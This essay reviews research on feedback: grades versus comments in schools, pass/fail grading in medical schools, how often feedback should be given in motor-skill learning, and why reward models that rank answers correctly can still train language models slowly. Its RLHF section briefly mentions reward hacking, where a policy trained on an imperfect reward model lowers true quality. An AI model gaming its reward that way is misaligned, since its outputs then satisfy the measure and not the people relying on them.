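| Feedback | School marks | Words, session 1 | Words, session 3 | Ideas, session 1 | Ideas, session 3 |
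|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | High | 18.8 | 24.3 | 19.4 | 25.0 |
| Comment | Low | 10.1 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 14.3 |
| Grade | High | 19.6 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 14.9 |
| Grade | Low | 9.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 8.5 |
| Grade and comment | High | 19.6 | 11.8 | 18.7 | 15.0 |
| Grade and comment | Low | 9.6 | 5.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 |

Scores on the word task rose by about 30% among pupils who received only comments, but fell by 40% among those who received both comments and grades, whether they were high or low achievers. The second group received the same kind of comment as the first, so a lack of information can't explain why they did worse.

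Butler's other measures suggest that adding a grade made pupils pay less attention to the comment. Among pupils who got only a comment, 95% could later recall at least part of it, compared with 45% of those who also got a grade. Of the pupils whose only feedback was a suggestion to write more long words, more than 90% did so. When the suggestion came with a grade, only 35% did, hardly more than the 25% of graded pupils who wrote more long words after a comment recommending short ones.

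Interest also fell among the pupils who got grades. All the groups began at about 6 on a seven-point scale. The pupils who got comments ended slightly higher than they began, while both groups that got grades ended between 4.4 and 5.

The grades also seem to have worked as an incentive for some pupils. In the second session, high achievers who expected another grade scored about 25 on the word task, the same as those who expected a comment. In the last session, with no grade to come, the graded high achievers scored 16.5, compared with 24.3 for those who had received comments. Discouragement is an unlikely reason, because the graded pupils knew they had done well. Butler's explanation is that the grade had turned the task into a way of proving their ability, and they lost interest when the task no longer served that purpose.

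### Why more bits did not help

A grade from 40 to 99 has 60 possible values, so it can carry up to 5.9 bits of information, or somewhat less when the grades follow a bell curve. Butler's comments opened the same way for everyone and had only three possible suggestions for each task, so they could carry at most 1.6 bits. The suggestions also came from a list of aims that every pupil had heard at the start. Grades distinguished between performances much more finely, but pupils improved only when they received comments.

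Entropy doesn't measure how useful information is to the learner. A pupil who scores 74 knows roughly where they stand in the class, but not whether to look for longer words or more words. The comment provides that information, which may be all that matters for improving the next attempt. Comments could therefore work better than grades partly because they give more useful information, although attention or motivation must explain why adding a grade removed the advantage.

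### How far to trust Butler's result

Guskey (2019) observes in *Grades Versus Comments* that people who argue for comments without grades typically cite this experiment. It is a narrow basis for a school policy. Butler randomised whole classes, four to each kind of feedback, but analysed the 132 pupils as independent, even though a disruptive lesson or an unusually keen class could have affected many scores at once. The experiment lasted two days, and its grades ranked pupils against one another. Grades of that kind are the most likely to direct pupils' attention to themselves, and a mark for meeting a fixed standard might do less harm. Butler wanted further research to establish whether the effects were reliable.

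An earlier experiment by Butler supports part of the result. In *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler and Nisan (1986) gave 261 pupils in nine classes comments, grades or no feedback. Performance improved more with comments than with either alternative. No group received both comments and grades.

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a comment to a grade helps students. In a 1958 study by Page, described in *Phi Delta Kappan*, students who got a standard comment with their grade later scored higher than students who got only a grade, and individual comments helped even more. In Butler's word task, students who got a comment with their grade did worse than students who got only a grade.

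In *Grade Expectations*, Koenka (2015) randomly assigned 13 mathematics and science classes, with 161 students, at a girls' secondary school to receive grades, comments, both or neither after an important test. Students who got both became less confident of their ability, but their interest in the subject rose, much as it did among students who got only comments. This contradicts Butler's finding that a grade cancels the motivating effect of a comment. However, Koenka measured motivation rather than later learning, and her experiment, like Butler's, is weakened by having few classes per condition (about three).

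A 2019 meta-analysis by Koenka and colleagues combined evidence from primary and secondary schools. Students who received grades had lower achievement and less favourable motivation than students who received comments. Compared with no feedback, grades raised achievement but harmed motivation. So grades can help students learn while making them enjoy it less, either because they learn something useful from the grades or because they work to earn them.

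*Should You Show the Grade*, by the American measurement council NCME (2026), points out that most of these studies compared grades with comments as alternatives. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't show whether teachers who already write comments should also show the grade. There are signs that the harm from showing it is partly temporary, with performance dropping at first and recovering as students get used to seeing grades. Butler's experiment was too short to detect such a recovery.

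### Medical schools that dropped grades

Replacing letter grades with pass or fail makes feedback coarser without adding comments, so it seems a good test of whether finer grades help. Many medical schools have made this change, usually to reduce stress. The number of American schools using only two grades in required hospital placements rose from 14 in 2018 to 20 by 2022, according to *Two-Tiered Grading in Required Clerkships*.

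*Evaluating a grading change at UCSD school of medicine* (McDuff, McDuff and colleagues, 2014) compared students at the University of California, San Diego before and after the school stopped awarding honours in the second year. The 243 students in the two earlier year groups were graded honours, pass or fail throughout their first two years, apart from the first term. The next year group, of 117 students, had only pass or fail in the second year. The courses and exams stayed essentially the same, which makes the comparison fairly clean.

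Scores fell between the first and second years in all the groups, by 1.65 percentage points for students who could still earn honours and by 3.25 for those who could not. The extra drop of 1.6 points is about 0.3 standard deviations, as large as the average benefit of seeing correct answers in computer lessons. But on the national licensing exam, students who could not earn honours averaged 231.7 and the others 230.0, a difference that chance could easily explain.

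Incentives explain this pattern more easily than information does. A final grade comes too late to help students prepare for that exam, though it might help with the next one. But the prospect of honours gives them a reason to study beforehand. The school awarded honours to a fixed share of students, so those who wanted them had to beat their classmates. All students had strong reasons to do well on the licensing exam, whichever grading system the school used.

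Changing the grading scale also affected the examiners at Aalborg University in Denmark. In 2018, its medical school replaced a seven-step scale with pass or fail in the fifth year and made the opposite change for some fourth-year exams. *Pass/Fail Versus Tiered Grades and Academic Performance in Undergraduate Medical Education* (Modrau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,164 exams from before and after the changes. Students failed 3.3% of the pass-or-fail exams and 2.0% of the graded ones. The difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted the lowest passing grade as a fail.

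One explanation is that an examiner with seven grades can give a weak student the lowest pass as a warning, while an examiner with only pass and fail must either fail the student or pass them without a warning. Some students who would have barely passed on the old scale may then fail on the new one. A pass therefore needn't mean the same thing on both scales, and the Danish change altered the standard for passing as well as the amount of detail in the grades.

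With a failure rate of 3.3%, a pass-or-fail result has an entropy of only 0.21 bits. If final grades gave these students important information, replacing them with pass-or-fail results should have noticeably hurt their performance. Modrau and colleagues found no trend in licensing exam grades, but their data begin in 2019, after the reform, so they provide little basis for comparison with earlier years. The students also saw patients and discussed cases with tutors every week, and probably learned much more about their weaknesses that way than from a grade.

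Results at other schools were similar. McDuff and colleagues cite a study by Bloodgood and others at the University of Virginia, where a change from letter grades to pass or fail had no detectable effect on course results, licensing exams or attendance, and students felt better. The school still gave honours to the top fifth, which kept part of the old competition for students who wanted them. According to *The relationship between academic assessment and psychological distress among medical students*, 70% of the students who sought honours said this had made them more stressed, while 92% of those who decided not to said the decision had made them less stressed.

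### Information or motivation?

Of the changes in feedback compared here, giving students the correct answer instead of only telling them whether they were right is the one whose benefit most likely comes from the extra information. Both kinds of feedback tell students when they were wrong, and neither ranks them against others, so there is little reason for one to motivate them more. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the averages come from partly different studies. Too much help of this kind can also make students rely on it.

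The benefit of an explanation is harder to interpret because an explanation is also a short lesson, and a student might have learned just as much from reading it before attempting the question. To measure its value as feedback, researchers would have to give another group the same explanations for the same length of time, without matching them to the students' mistakes.

If adding a grade to a comment harms learning, the cause must be attention or motivation, because the student still gets all the information in the comment. Studies that compare a grade alone with a comment alone can't separate the causes, because the two differ in what they tell students, how much they lead students to compare themselves with others, and what students expect to gain from them. These studies still show that a grade can help less than a comment that has only a few possible values, even when the grade is more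 discriminating.

Studies of pass-or-fail grading have the opposite problem from Butler's experiment, because they remove detailed feedback and the incentive to earn higher grades at the same time. A university could separate the two by deciding what students see independently of what goes on their transcripts. Some students would see their exact marks and others only whether they had passed. Half of each group would have letter grades on their transcripts, and the other half only a pass or fail. If students who saw their exact marks later did better even when their transcripts showed only a pass or fail, the information itself would be helping. If only the transcript made a difference, a finer scale would be helping by making students work harder.

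## Can helpful feedback make people depend on it?

A recruit learning to shoot can hear after every round how far the bullet landed from the centre of the target. On a battlefield, dust, smoke or poor light may hide whether a shot hit anything. In *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a report for the US Army, Schmidt and Shapiro (1988) warned that trainers could therefore give too much feedback. Recruits who always hear their results might shoot well on the range but badly when they no longer get that information.

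This idea, called the guidance hypothesis, goes back to a 1984 review by Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter. According to the hypothesis, frequent and precise feedback guides learners to the right movement while they practise, but they come to depend on it. Someone who always hears the result has little need to notice how a correct movement feels, so they don't learn to detect their own mistakes. They may also keep correcting errors that are only random variation.

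The cost of those needless corrections is easy to work out. Suppose a recruit's aim is exactly right, but the shots scatter to the left and right with a standard deviation of 5 cm. If the recruit leaves the aim alone, the scatter stays the same. But a recruit who hears that a shot went 6 cm left, and moves the aim 6 cm to the right, adds the last shot's random error to the next one's. Doing this after every shot raises the standard deviation to √(5² + 5²), or 7.1 cm. More generally, a learner who corrects a share k of each error ends up multiplying the variance of their shots by

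2 / (2 − k)

Full correction (k = 1) doubles the variance, while correcting a fifth of each error raises it by only 11%. But a recruit whose aim is 20 cm off needs to correct it, so feedback after every shot is most useful at the start. An ideal learner would make smaller corrections as their aim improved, and extra feedback would never hurt them, but the guidance hypothesis is about people, who may not reduce their corrections in this way.

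### Giving feedback less often

The simplest way to test the hypothesis is to give feedback after only some attempts. In two early experiments that Schmidt and Shapiro describe, everyone heard ten results, some people after every attempt and others after every tenth attempt. The second group did worse during practice but better on a later test without feedback. However, they had made 100 attempts and the first group only ten, so the extra practice could explain their advantage.

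Schmidt and Shapiro removed this problem by giving two groups of 16 students the same amount of practice. The students moved a slide along a track, reversing direction twice, and tried to take exactly 550 milliseconds. Each made 102 attempts. One group heard their time after every attempt and the other after every third. When tested without feedback ten minutes and two days later, the two groups did not differ significantly.

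A fading schedule gives frequent feedback at first and less later. A trainer might report every shot on the first day, every second shot on the next and every fifth after that. This fits the calculation above, because a beginner's errors come mostly from a wrong aim, while a better shooter's are mostly scatter. In the best-known experiment, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) taught people to move a lever in a complicated pattern, with feedback either on every attempt or on half of them, on a fading schedule. The meta-analysis *Does Frequent Augmented Feedback Really Degrade Learning?* (Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer, 2007) lists the benefit of less feedback in this study as 0.67 standard deviations, with 58 participants.

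### Giving it later

With summary feedback, the learner makes a set of attempts and sees the results of all of them only after finishing the set. In another of Schmidt and Shapiro's experiments, 72 students each made 140 attempts at a movement that should take exactly one second. The experimenter showed them a graph of their times after every 1, 5, 10 or 15 attempts, depending on the group.

During practice, longer summaries made people less accurate. The students' average times were off by 22 milliseconds in the group that saw a graph after every attempt, and by 32, 48 and 52 milliseconds in the others. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did not differ significantly. After two days the order had reversed. The students who had seen every result at once were now off by 51 milliseconds, and those who had waited for 15 results were off by 26. (One sentence of the report swaps these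 two groups, but its abstract gives this order, and so does the abstract of the journal version by Schmidt, Young and colleagues (1989).)

These figures measure how far a student's average time was from the goal. The scatter of each student's times was nearly the same in every group in the test two days later, at 21 to 24 milliseconds. During practice it was 31 milliseconds with immediate feedback and 26 with the longest summaries. Needless corrections would produce a difference in that direction, but it was not significant. So the clearest effect was on how well people kept to the goal time. Those who had seen each result immediately drifted further from it during the last test, while those with the longest summaries improved.

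Schmidt and Shapiro suggest that having to wait for feedback makes people judge their own attempts. In a 1978 experiment by Hogan and Yanowitz, people who had to guess their error before hearing it kept up their performance when feedback stopped, while others got worse. But the first group also kept guessing during the test, which may have helped them. In an experiment with 64 students, Schmidt and Shapiro varied guessing in practice and guessing in the test separately, and found that guessing made no significant difference ten minutes after practice. They report some support for the idea across their experiments.

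In 1962, Lavery had already compared summaries of 20 attempts, immediate feedback, and both together. On later days without feedback, people who had received only summaries did best, and those who had received both did about as badly as those who had received only immediate feedback. Lack of information can't explain why the group given both did worse than the summary group, because it received the same summaries. Butler's pupils likewise lost the benefit of a comment when a grade came with it.

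### Saying nothing about small errors

With bandwidth feedback, learners hear about an error only if it is larger than some limit. If the limit were 10 cm, a recruit with perfect aim and a 5 cm scatter would hear nothing after about 95% of shots, and would have no reason to change anything. Learners who hear nothing can still infer that the shot was close enough, but they learn the size of an error only when it is over the limit.

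Marschall and colleagues describe an experiment in which Goodwin and Meeuwsen (1995) used this method to teach golf putting. Each person made 100 practice putts. One group heard the result of every putt, and another heard it only when the distance was wrong by more than 10%. For a third group the limit shrank from 20% to 5%, and for a fourth it grew from zero to 20%, so that feedback became less frequent. The group that heard every result did best during practice, but the 10% group did best on the later tests. Marschall and colleagues point out, though, that in this and most similar studies people reached their final level within the first one or two blocks of practice, so most of the feedback came when they had little left to learn.

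*Effects of traditional and reversed bandwidth knowledge of results on motor learning* (Cauraugh, Chen and Radlo, 1993) reports an experiment on whether bandwidth feedback works only because there is less of it. The 48 participants each made 60 attempts at a timing task. One group heard their result only when their error was outside a limit, and a second, "reversed" group heard it only when their error was inside the limit. Each group had a matched control group that heard results on the same schedule, regardless of their own errors. In a test straight after practice, both bandwidth groups' average times were closer to the goal than their controls' were. The reversed group also reliably changed their movements after attempts with no result, which for them meant a large error. They were therefore using the absence of a result as information, and the benefit did not come simply from hearing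 fewer results.

*Benefits of Bandwidth Feedback in Learning a Complex Gymnastic Skill* (2013) extends the finding to a real sport. Gymnasts who heard only about errors in the key elements did better on later tests than those who received more feedback.

### What the averages show

Individual experiments on this question are small, and their results conflict. In Wulf, Shea and Matschiner (1998), *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, more feedback helped people learn slalom movements on a ski simulator. *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016) used sound as feedback to teach people a new way of coordinating their arm joints. Those who heard it on every attempt did better than those who heard it on half, both immediately and later.

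*Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning* (2024) compared giving people feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts at a balance task. Only the 67% group improved significantly. The paper presents these results as support for the guidance hypothesis, but a significant improvement in only one group doesn't establish that the groups differed. The hypothesis also gives no particular reason why feedback on 33% of attempts should fail.

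Marschall and colleagues combined 40 studies that compared full with reduced feedback. The table gives the average effects on accuracy in standard deviations, where a negative number means people with less feedback did worse. It also shows how many studies fit the guidance hypothesis because they found that less feedback significantly hurt performance during practice or significantly improved it later.

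| Time of measurement | Average effect of less feedback | Studies included that fitted | Studies left out that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| During practice | −0.21 | 14 of 25 | 4 of 43 |
| A few minutes later | 0.15 | 11 of 22 | 2 of 28 |
| At least a day later | 0.22 | 15 of 25 | 4 of 23 |

The averages follow the predicted pattern, but they are small. An effect of 0.22 means that the average person with less feedback would beat 59% of those with full feedback. The last two columns suggest that even this is too high. Marschall and colleagues left out studies that reported too few statistics, and researchers often omit them for results that are not significant. Among studies that tested people at least a day later, 60% of those included fitted the hypothesis, compared with 17% of those left out. If the 19 left-out studies that did not fit the hypothesis had an average effect of zero, adding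 them would roughly halve the 0.22.

Researchers also seem to have read too much into favourable results. Marschall and colleagues point to a 1989 paper by Wulf and Schmidt with 23 results, six of them significant. Only one of the six fitted the hypothesis, but Wulf and Schmidt treated it in their discussion as general support for the hypothesis.

The benefit was larger in some kinds of study, reaching 0.55 a day or more later when people had made more than 90 practice attempts, and 0.38 in simple laboratory tasks. Sports tasks showed no consistent pattern. The difference between tasks makes some sense, because a golfer can see where the ball stops without being told, while someone trying to move a slide in exactly one second has much less information of their own and so more reason to depend on the experimenter. But Marschall and colleagues divided the studies in many ways, and some groups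 contained very few studies, so a few large effects could have arisen by chance. The predicted pattern was also clearer in the studies they rated as poor than in those they rated as good.

In a newer analysis, McKay and colleagues tested whether the benefit grows with time. They registered their methods in advance and found 74 suitable articles. Most lacked some of the data, so the researchers asked the authors for it or measured the published graphs. An early report, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covers 37 studies with 1,145 people. Reduced feedback helped by 0.21 standard deviations on tests about a day later and by 0.06 on immediate tests. The difference between the two was not significant (p = 0.47), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear nearly half the time even if the delay made no difference.

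This doesn't rule out a small benefit. The studies averaged about 31 people, and an experiment with two groups of 15 would detect a true effect of 0.21 less than one time in ten. It would need more than 350 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small studies also exaggerate effects when researchers mainly publish significant results. McKay, Bacelar and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on ways to motivate people who are learning movements and estimated the studies' average power at 6%, barely above the 5% of studies that would find a significant result if there were no effect. They concluded that selective reporting had greatly inflated the published benefits.

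### Dependence or unfamiliar conditions?

If reduced feedback does help a little, it may be because a test without feedback resembles the practice of people who received less of it. The conditions are new for people who received full feedback, and they may do worse for that reason alone, even if they learned the movement just as well and don't neglect their own senses.

Marschall and colleagues favour this explanation because, where reduced feedback had a clear benefit, the benefit usually shrank between the first few minutes and the next day, as we would expect if people only need time to get used to the change. But the overall average benefit rose slightly, from 0.15 to 0.22, so the evidence for this explanation is not strong either. The distinction makes little difference for the recruit, because there is no feedback on a battlefield either. But if unfamiliar conditions are the problem,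 a trainer could add some practice without feedback rather than reduce feedback throughout.

### What people keep after learning from hits and misses

The experiments so far mostly varied how often or when people received feedback. In reaching experiments with a rotated cursor, people either saw the cursor or learned only whether they had hit the target. These experiments seem to provide better evidence that what people learn from coarse feedback lasts.

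People who adapt to a rotated cursor soon drift back to their old aim when the experimenter removes the visible errors. Shmuelof, Huang and colleagues (2012), in *Overcoming motor "forgetting" through reinforcement of learned actions*, looked for a way to prevent this. *The interplay between cerebellum and basal ganglia in motor adaptation* (2019) describes their procedure. Participants first made 60 reaches with the cursor rotated by 30°, then another 80 in which some saw the cursor and others learned only whether they had hit the target. Everyone then saw the cursor for 30 reaches with a 45° rotation. In the last phase, the screen showed every reach as on target, whatever the person did.

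People who had always seen the cursor tended to drift back to their original aim. Those who had spent a period seeing only whether they hit or missed returned to the aim they had learned for the 30° rotation, as if it had become their normal one. Among people who saw both the cursor and whether they had hit the target, only some drifted back to their original aim.

Shmuelof and colleagues propose that people have two learning systems. One responds to the size and direction of an error and ignores success. It learns and forgets quickly. The other repeats whatever succeeded, and it learns more slowly but forgets less. A visible cursor mainly trains the first system, and hits and misses train the second.

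*Effective reinforcement learning following cerebellar damage requires a balance* (Therrien, Wolpert and Bastian, 2016) reports similar results when people learned from hits and misses from the start. Three groups of 20 young adults learned a 15° shift over 320 reaches and then made 100 reaches without feedback. During learning, one group saw the cursor and the other two received only hits and misses as feedback. For one of those two, the criterion for a hit followed a fixed schedule. For the other, a reach counted as a hit if it went further in the right direction than the average of the person's last ten reaches. All three groups learned the shift. By the last 40 reaches without feedback, the cursor group had lost a significant part of it, while the other two had kept nearly all of it.

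The researchers also tested people with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that adjusts movements in response to errors. With feedback about hits and misses, the 12 patients learned less than healthy people of the same age but kept what they had learned. With the cursor, they seemed to learn almost the whole shift but lost it as soon as the cursor disappeared. Late in practice, they still set off towards the wrong place and curved towards the right one as they watched the cursor. They depended on the cursor to steer each reach and had learned little that they could use without it.

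### Keeping a strategy

Healthy people may retain what they learned from hits and misses because they are aware of the strategy they are using. Someone who has worked out that they should aim to the left can keep following that rule without feedback.

In *The relationship between reinforcement and explicit control during visuomotor adaptation*, Codol, Holland and Galea (2018) tested this with 80 people. All learned to correct for a 20° shift while they could see the cursor. Half then made 200 more reaches in which they were told only whether they had hit or missed the target, while the others could also see the cursor. Before a final 200 reaches without feedback, the researchers told half of each group to carry on as before. They explained the shift to the other half and told them to stop aiming away from the target.

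Among those told to carry on, the hit-or-miss group kept much more of the shift than the cursor group, as in the earlier studies, but this advantage disappeared among those told to stop. If hits and misses had trained an automatic habit, much of the shift should have remained even after people were told to drop their strategy.

In a second experiment, Codol and colleagues made conscious aiming difficult for two of three groups of ten people. One group had to start moving within 0.3 seconds of seeing the target, which is too little time to work out a different aim. The other learned the shift so gradually that they hardly noticed it. When the cursor disappeared and the only feedback was hit or miss, neither group could stay on target. The third group, who knew about the shift and had about a second to prepare, could stay on target.

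A small part of this learning seems to be automatic. In *Implicit reward-based motor learning* (2023), people learned from hits and misses to shift their reaches by 7.5° or 25°. When the feedback stopped and the researchers told them to move straight to the target, their reaches were still 2° to 3° off in the learned direction, about a third of the smaller shift and a tenth of the larger one. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* (2024), a review, also concludes that only a small portion of learning from hits and misses is automatic. There may still be two systems, but the lasting one appears to be largely deliberate aiming, which people can stop when asked.

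### Coarse feedback or late feedback?

Hit-or-miss feedback usually differs from a visible cursor in timing as well as detail. People can steer by a cursor during the movement, but they learn whether they hit or missed only at the end. Ikegami, Flanagan and Wolpert (2022), in *Reach adaption to a visuomotor gain with terminal error feedback*, separated timing from detail. They gradually changed the cursor's speed so that people had to shorten a 10 cm reach to 7.5 cm. One group saw the cursor throughout each reach, and another saw only where it ended up. Both groups then made 60 reaches with only hit-or-miss feedback. Performance soon deteriorated in the group that had seen the cursor throughout, but not in the other group.

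The end point is much more informative than a hit or a miss, so people can retain what they learn from detailed feedback if it comes after the movement. The groups had only nine and ten people, and the second group was already used to moving without a cursor. Still, the result is hard to explain if detail itself makes learning fade.

People usually misjudge the position of an unseen hand by a few centimetres. In *Correcting for natural visuo-proprioceptive matching errors based on reward*, 12 participants learned to correct this error in two ways. In one they saw a cursor, and in the other the target turned green when the hand reached it. The colour change showed only whether the hand had reached the target, but it came during the movement, and people had up to ten seconds to search. Over the next 60 reaches without feedback, they drifted back to their original errors after both kinds of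 practice. The task differs from learning a rotation, so the comparison with Ikegami and colleagues' study is loose, but in both experiments learning faded when people had been able to steer by the feedback.

The evidence that people retain more from coarser feedback is therefore weak. Studies that gave feedback less often found at most a small benefit, and the feedback they did give was usually just as detailed. The reaching experiments did compare coarse with detailed feedback, but they tested people within the same session, and conscious strategy or timing could also explain the results. Magill and Wood, and Reeve and colleagues, even found that more precise feedback led to better performance after the feedback stopped. For an instructor, the safest conclusion is the one Marschall and colleagues draw, that learners don't need feedback after every attempt.

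## Why can a reward model that ranks answers correctly still teach slowly?

Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly. They could calculate how fast a given reward model should train a language model because the formula by which each reward changes the policy is known. With people, researchers have to infer from behaviour how a learner used feedback.

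### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a policy has only three possible answers to a prompt. It gives the worst with probability 0.5, the middling one with probability 0.3 and the best with probability 0.2. Behind each probability is an adjustable number, the answer's logit, and raising it makes that answer more probable and the others less. Policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to

p × (r − average reward)

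where p is the answer's probability and r is its reward.

Suppose a model gives three answers, from worst to best, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. One reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, which ranks all three pairs correctly. The average reward is 0.507, so the push on the best answer is 0.2 × (0.52 − 0.507), or 0.0026. A second reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0.8, wrongly ranking the middle answer above the best. Its average reward is 0.46, so the push is 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.46), or 0.068, which is 26 times as strong.

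This lead doesn't last, because the swapped rewards push the policy even harder towards the middling answer. As the policy gives that answer more often, the average reward rises. Once the average passes 0.8, the best answer scores below it, and training pushes the policy away from the best answer until it gives the middling one almost every time. The correct rewards would eventually lead to the best answer, but very slowly.

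With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, they might never reach that point. Razin and colleagues' experiments used a penalty coefficient of 0.05. At that strength, the model that best balances reward and penalty gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/0.05), where r is the answer's reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Under the correct but closely spaced rewards, the best answer's probability would rise from 20% to 26% and stop there.

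### A minimum training time

Reward variance is the average squared distance between an answer's reward and the average reward, with each answer counted as often as the policy gives it:

reward variance = Σ p (r − average reward)²

The variance of the reward is 0.000061 for the correct rewards and 0.22 for the swapped ones. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two answers drawn at random from the policy. An answer the policy almost never gives hardly affects the variance, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the answers the policy gives now.

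Razin and colleagues' first theorem concerns the time a policy needs to improve by a chosen amount on a prompt. This time is at least

constant / (average reward variance)^(1/3)

where the average is over the training prompts, for the policy as it was at the start. Dividing the variance by eight doubles the minimum time, and dividing it by a thousand makes it ten times as long. The constant depends on the size of the improvement, the maximum length of an answer, the strength of the penalty and how sensitive the model's outputs are to its parameters.

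The first step of the proof is that low reward variance makes the gradient small. Each answer's contribution to the gradient contains the factor (r − average reward), and the typical size of that factor can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) had already established this. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also can't grow quickly, because when variance is low, the higher derivatives, which control this growth, are small too. The parameters therefore barely move for a long time, so neither the reward model's scores nor the true quality of the answers can improve much.

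The theorem gives only a minimum training time, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning. It also assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. For a policy with a separate logit for every answer, as in the example, the minimum time grows faster as variance falls, scaling with the inverse square root of the variance.

### Why ranking accuracy does not set the speed

A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to improve it and an almost completely inaccurate one that improves it quickly. The slow one ranks all the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal rewards. The fast one gives a single good answer a reward of 1 and all the others rewards near zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Its mistakes do little harm because they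 are all among answers with nearly equal rewards. Training time with the fast model depends mostly on how often the starting policy gives the good answer.

The fast reward model is almost a pass-or-fail marker. If a marker passed the good answer and failed the rest, none of its marks would be wrong, but Razin and colleagues count a tie between unequal answers as an error. If no two answers were equally good, this marker would therefore also score at most 0.2%. In the three-answer example, rewards of 0, 0 and 1 rank two of the three pairs correctly and push on the best answer with a strength of 0.16, more than either of the other reward models. So some of the reward models that are inaccurate by the theorem's definition are coarse but accurate in the ordinary sense.

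The full version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of ranking accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accurate reward models usually teach slowly. Accuracy is enough for some other uses, such as best-of-N sampling, in which a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters there, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

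Their third theorem is that the best reward model depends on the policy. Suppose there are two good answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else −1, while another does the same for B. A policy that often gives A but almost never gives B will learn quickly from the first model but slowly from the second, because nearly all of the policy's answers will get the same reward, −1, from the second.

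The researchers saw such differences with four public reward models, whose scores on RewardBench, a test of ranking accuracy, ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. For one version of Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, the reward model that scored 74.5 raised true quality by 0.320, compared with 0.278 for the one that scored 90.9. For Meta's own instruction-tuned version, the reward model that scored 90.9 did better, raising true quality by 0.124, compared with 0.097 for the other.

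### The Pythia experiment

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on about 8,300 prompts. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human judges to define the true quality of answers. They then trained five new reward models on pairs of answers ranked by ArmoRM. The five differed in the share of pairs that came from Pythia, which was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining pairs came from a public dataset.

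A sixth reward model multiplies ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts. It ranks every pair of answers as ArmoRM does, but on those prompts the scores of the two answers differ by only a thousandth as much.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy, Pythia's answers | Ranking accuracy, dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
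| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers first divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation across all prompts and answers. Each variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of that model's variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts. This division would have undone any compression applied equally to every prompt's scores, but when only half the prompts are compressed, the other half dominates each update.

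The compressed reward model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than ArmoRM, the model that defined true quality. But with more training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and reward hacking could then lower true quality. Policies trained with accurate rewards also reached a given quality with less drift from the starting model.

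Across the six reward models other than ArmoRM, reward variance had a correlation of 0.834 with the improvement in true quality after the first of six rounds of training. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.283 when measured on Pythia's own answers and −0.507 when measured on the dataset's answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.940, which makes sense because a policy needs rewards that are both far enough apart and mostly in the right order.

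These figures are very uncertain. With six reward models, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.834 runs from about 0.07 to 0.98. In four variations on the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41. The correlation for the combined measure was higher in three of them, at 0.73 to 0.89, but only 0.29 in the other.

The five newly trained reward models also can't show whether variance or accuracy matters more, because their variance and their accuracy on Pythia's answers rise together, with a correlation of 0.999. Only the compressed model separates the two. It is good evidence that a reward model can be perfectly accurate and still teach slowly, but it is artificial, and the reward models engineers use may not differ in this way.

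### What happens when training standardises the rewards

The method in these experiments keeps the size of the differences between rewards, whereas GRPO usually divides those differences by the rewards' standard deviation. In the three-answer example, dividing reverses the result.

| Rewards, worst to best | Pairs in the right order, of 3 | Standard deviation | Push on the best answer | Push after dividing |
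|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 3 | 0.0078 | 0.0026 | 0.33 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0.8 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.068 | 0.15 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

The closely spaced rewards now push more than twice as hard towards the best answer as the swapped ones do. The closely spaced rewards have the same effect as 0, 0.5 and 1, because adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number doesn't change the standardised values. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the general proof.

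Standardising each prompt's rewards, as GRPO does, would also give the compressed reward model the same standardised rewards as ArmoRM. Programs often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this makes a difference only if the rewards are extremely close together. The clearest result of the Pythia experiment should therefore mostly disappear under GRPO.

Razin and colleagues did not test this. They ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, and those runs don't show that higher variance improves true quality faster. For a small Pythia model, the reward model with the lowest variance, 0.405, gave the largest improvement, 0.131. The other three had variances of 0.528 to 0.549 and gave improvements of 0.067 to 0.101. For one of the Llama models, all four reward models gave nearly the same improvement.

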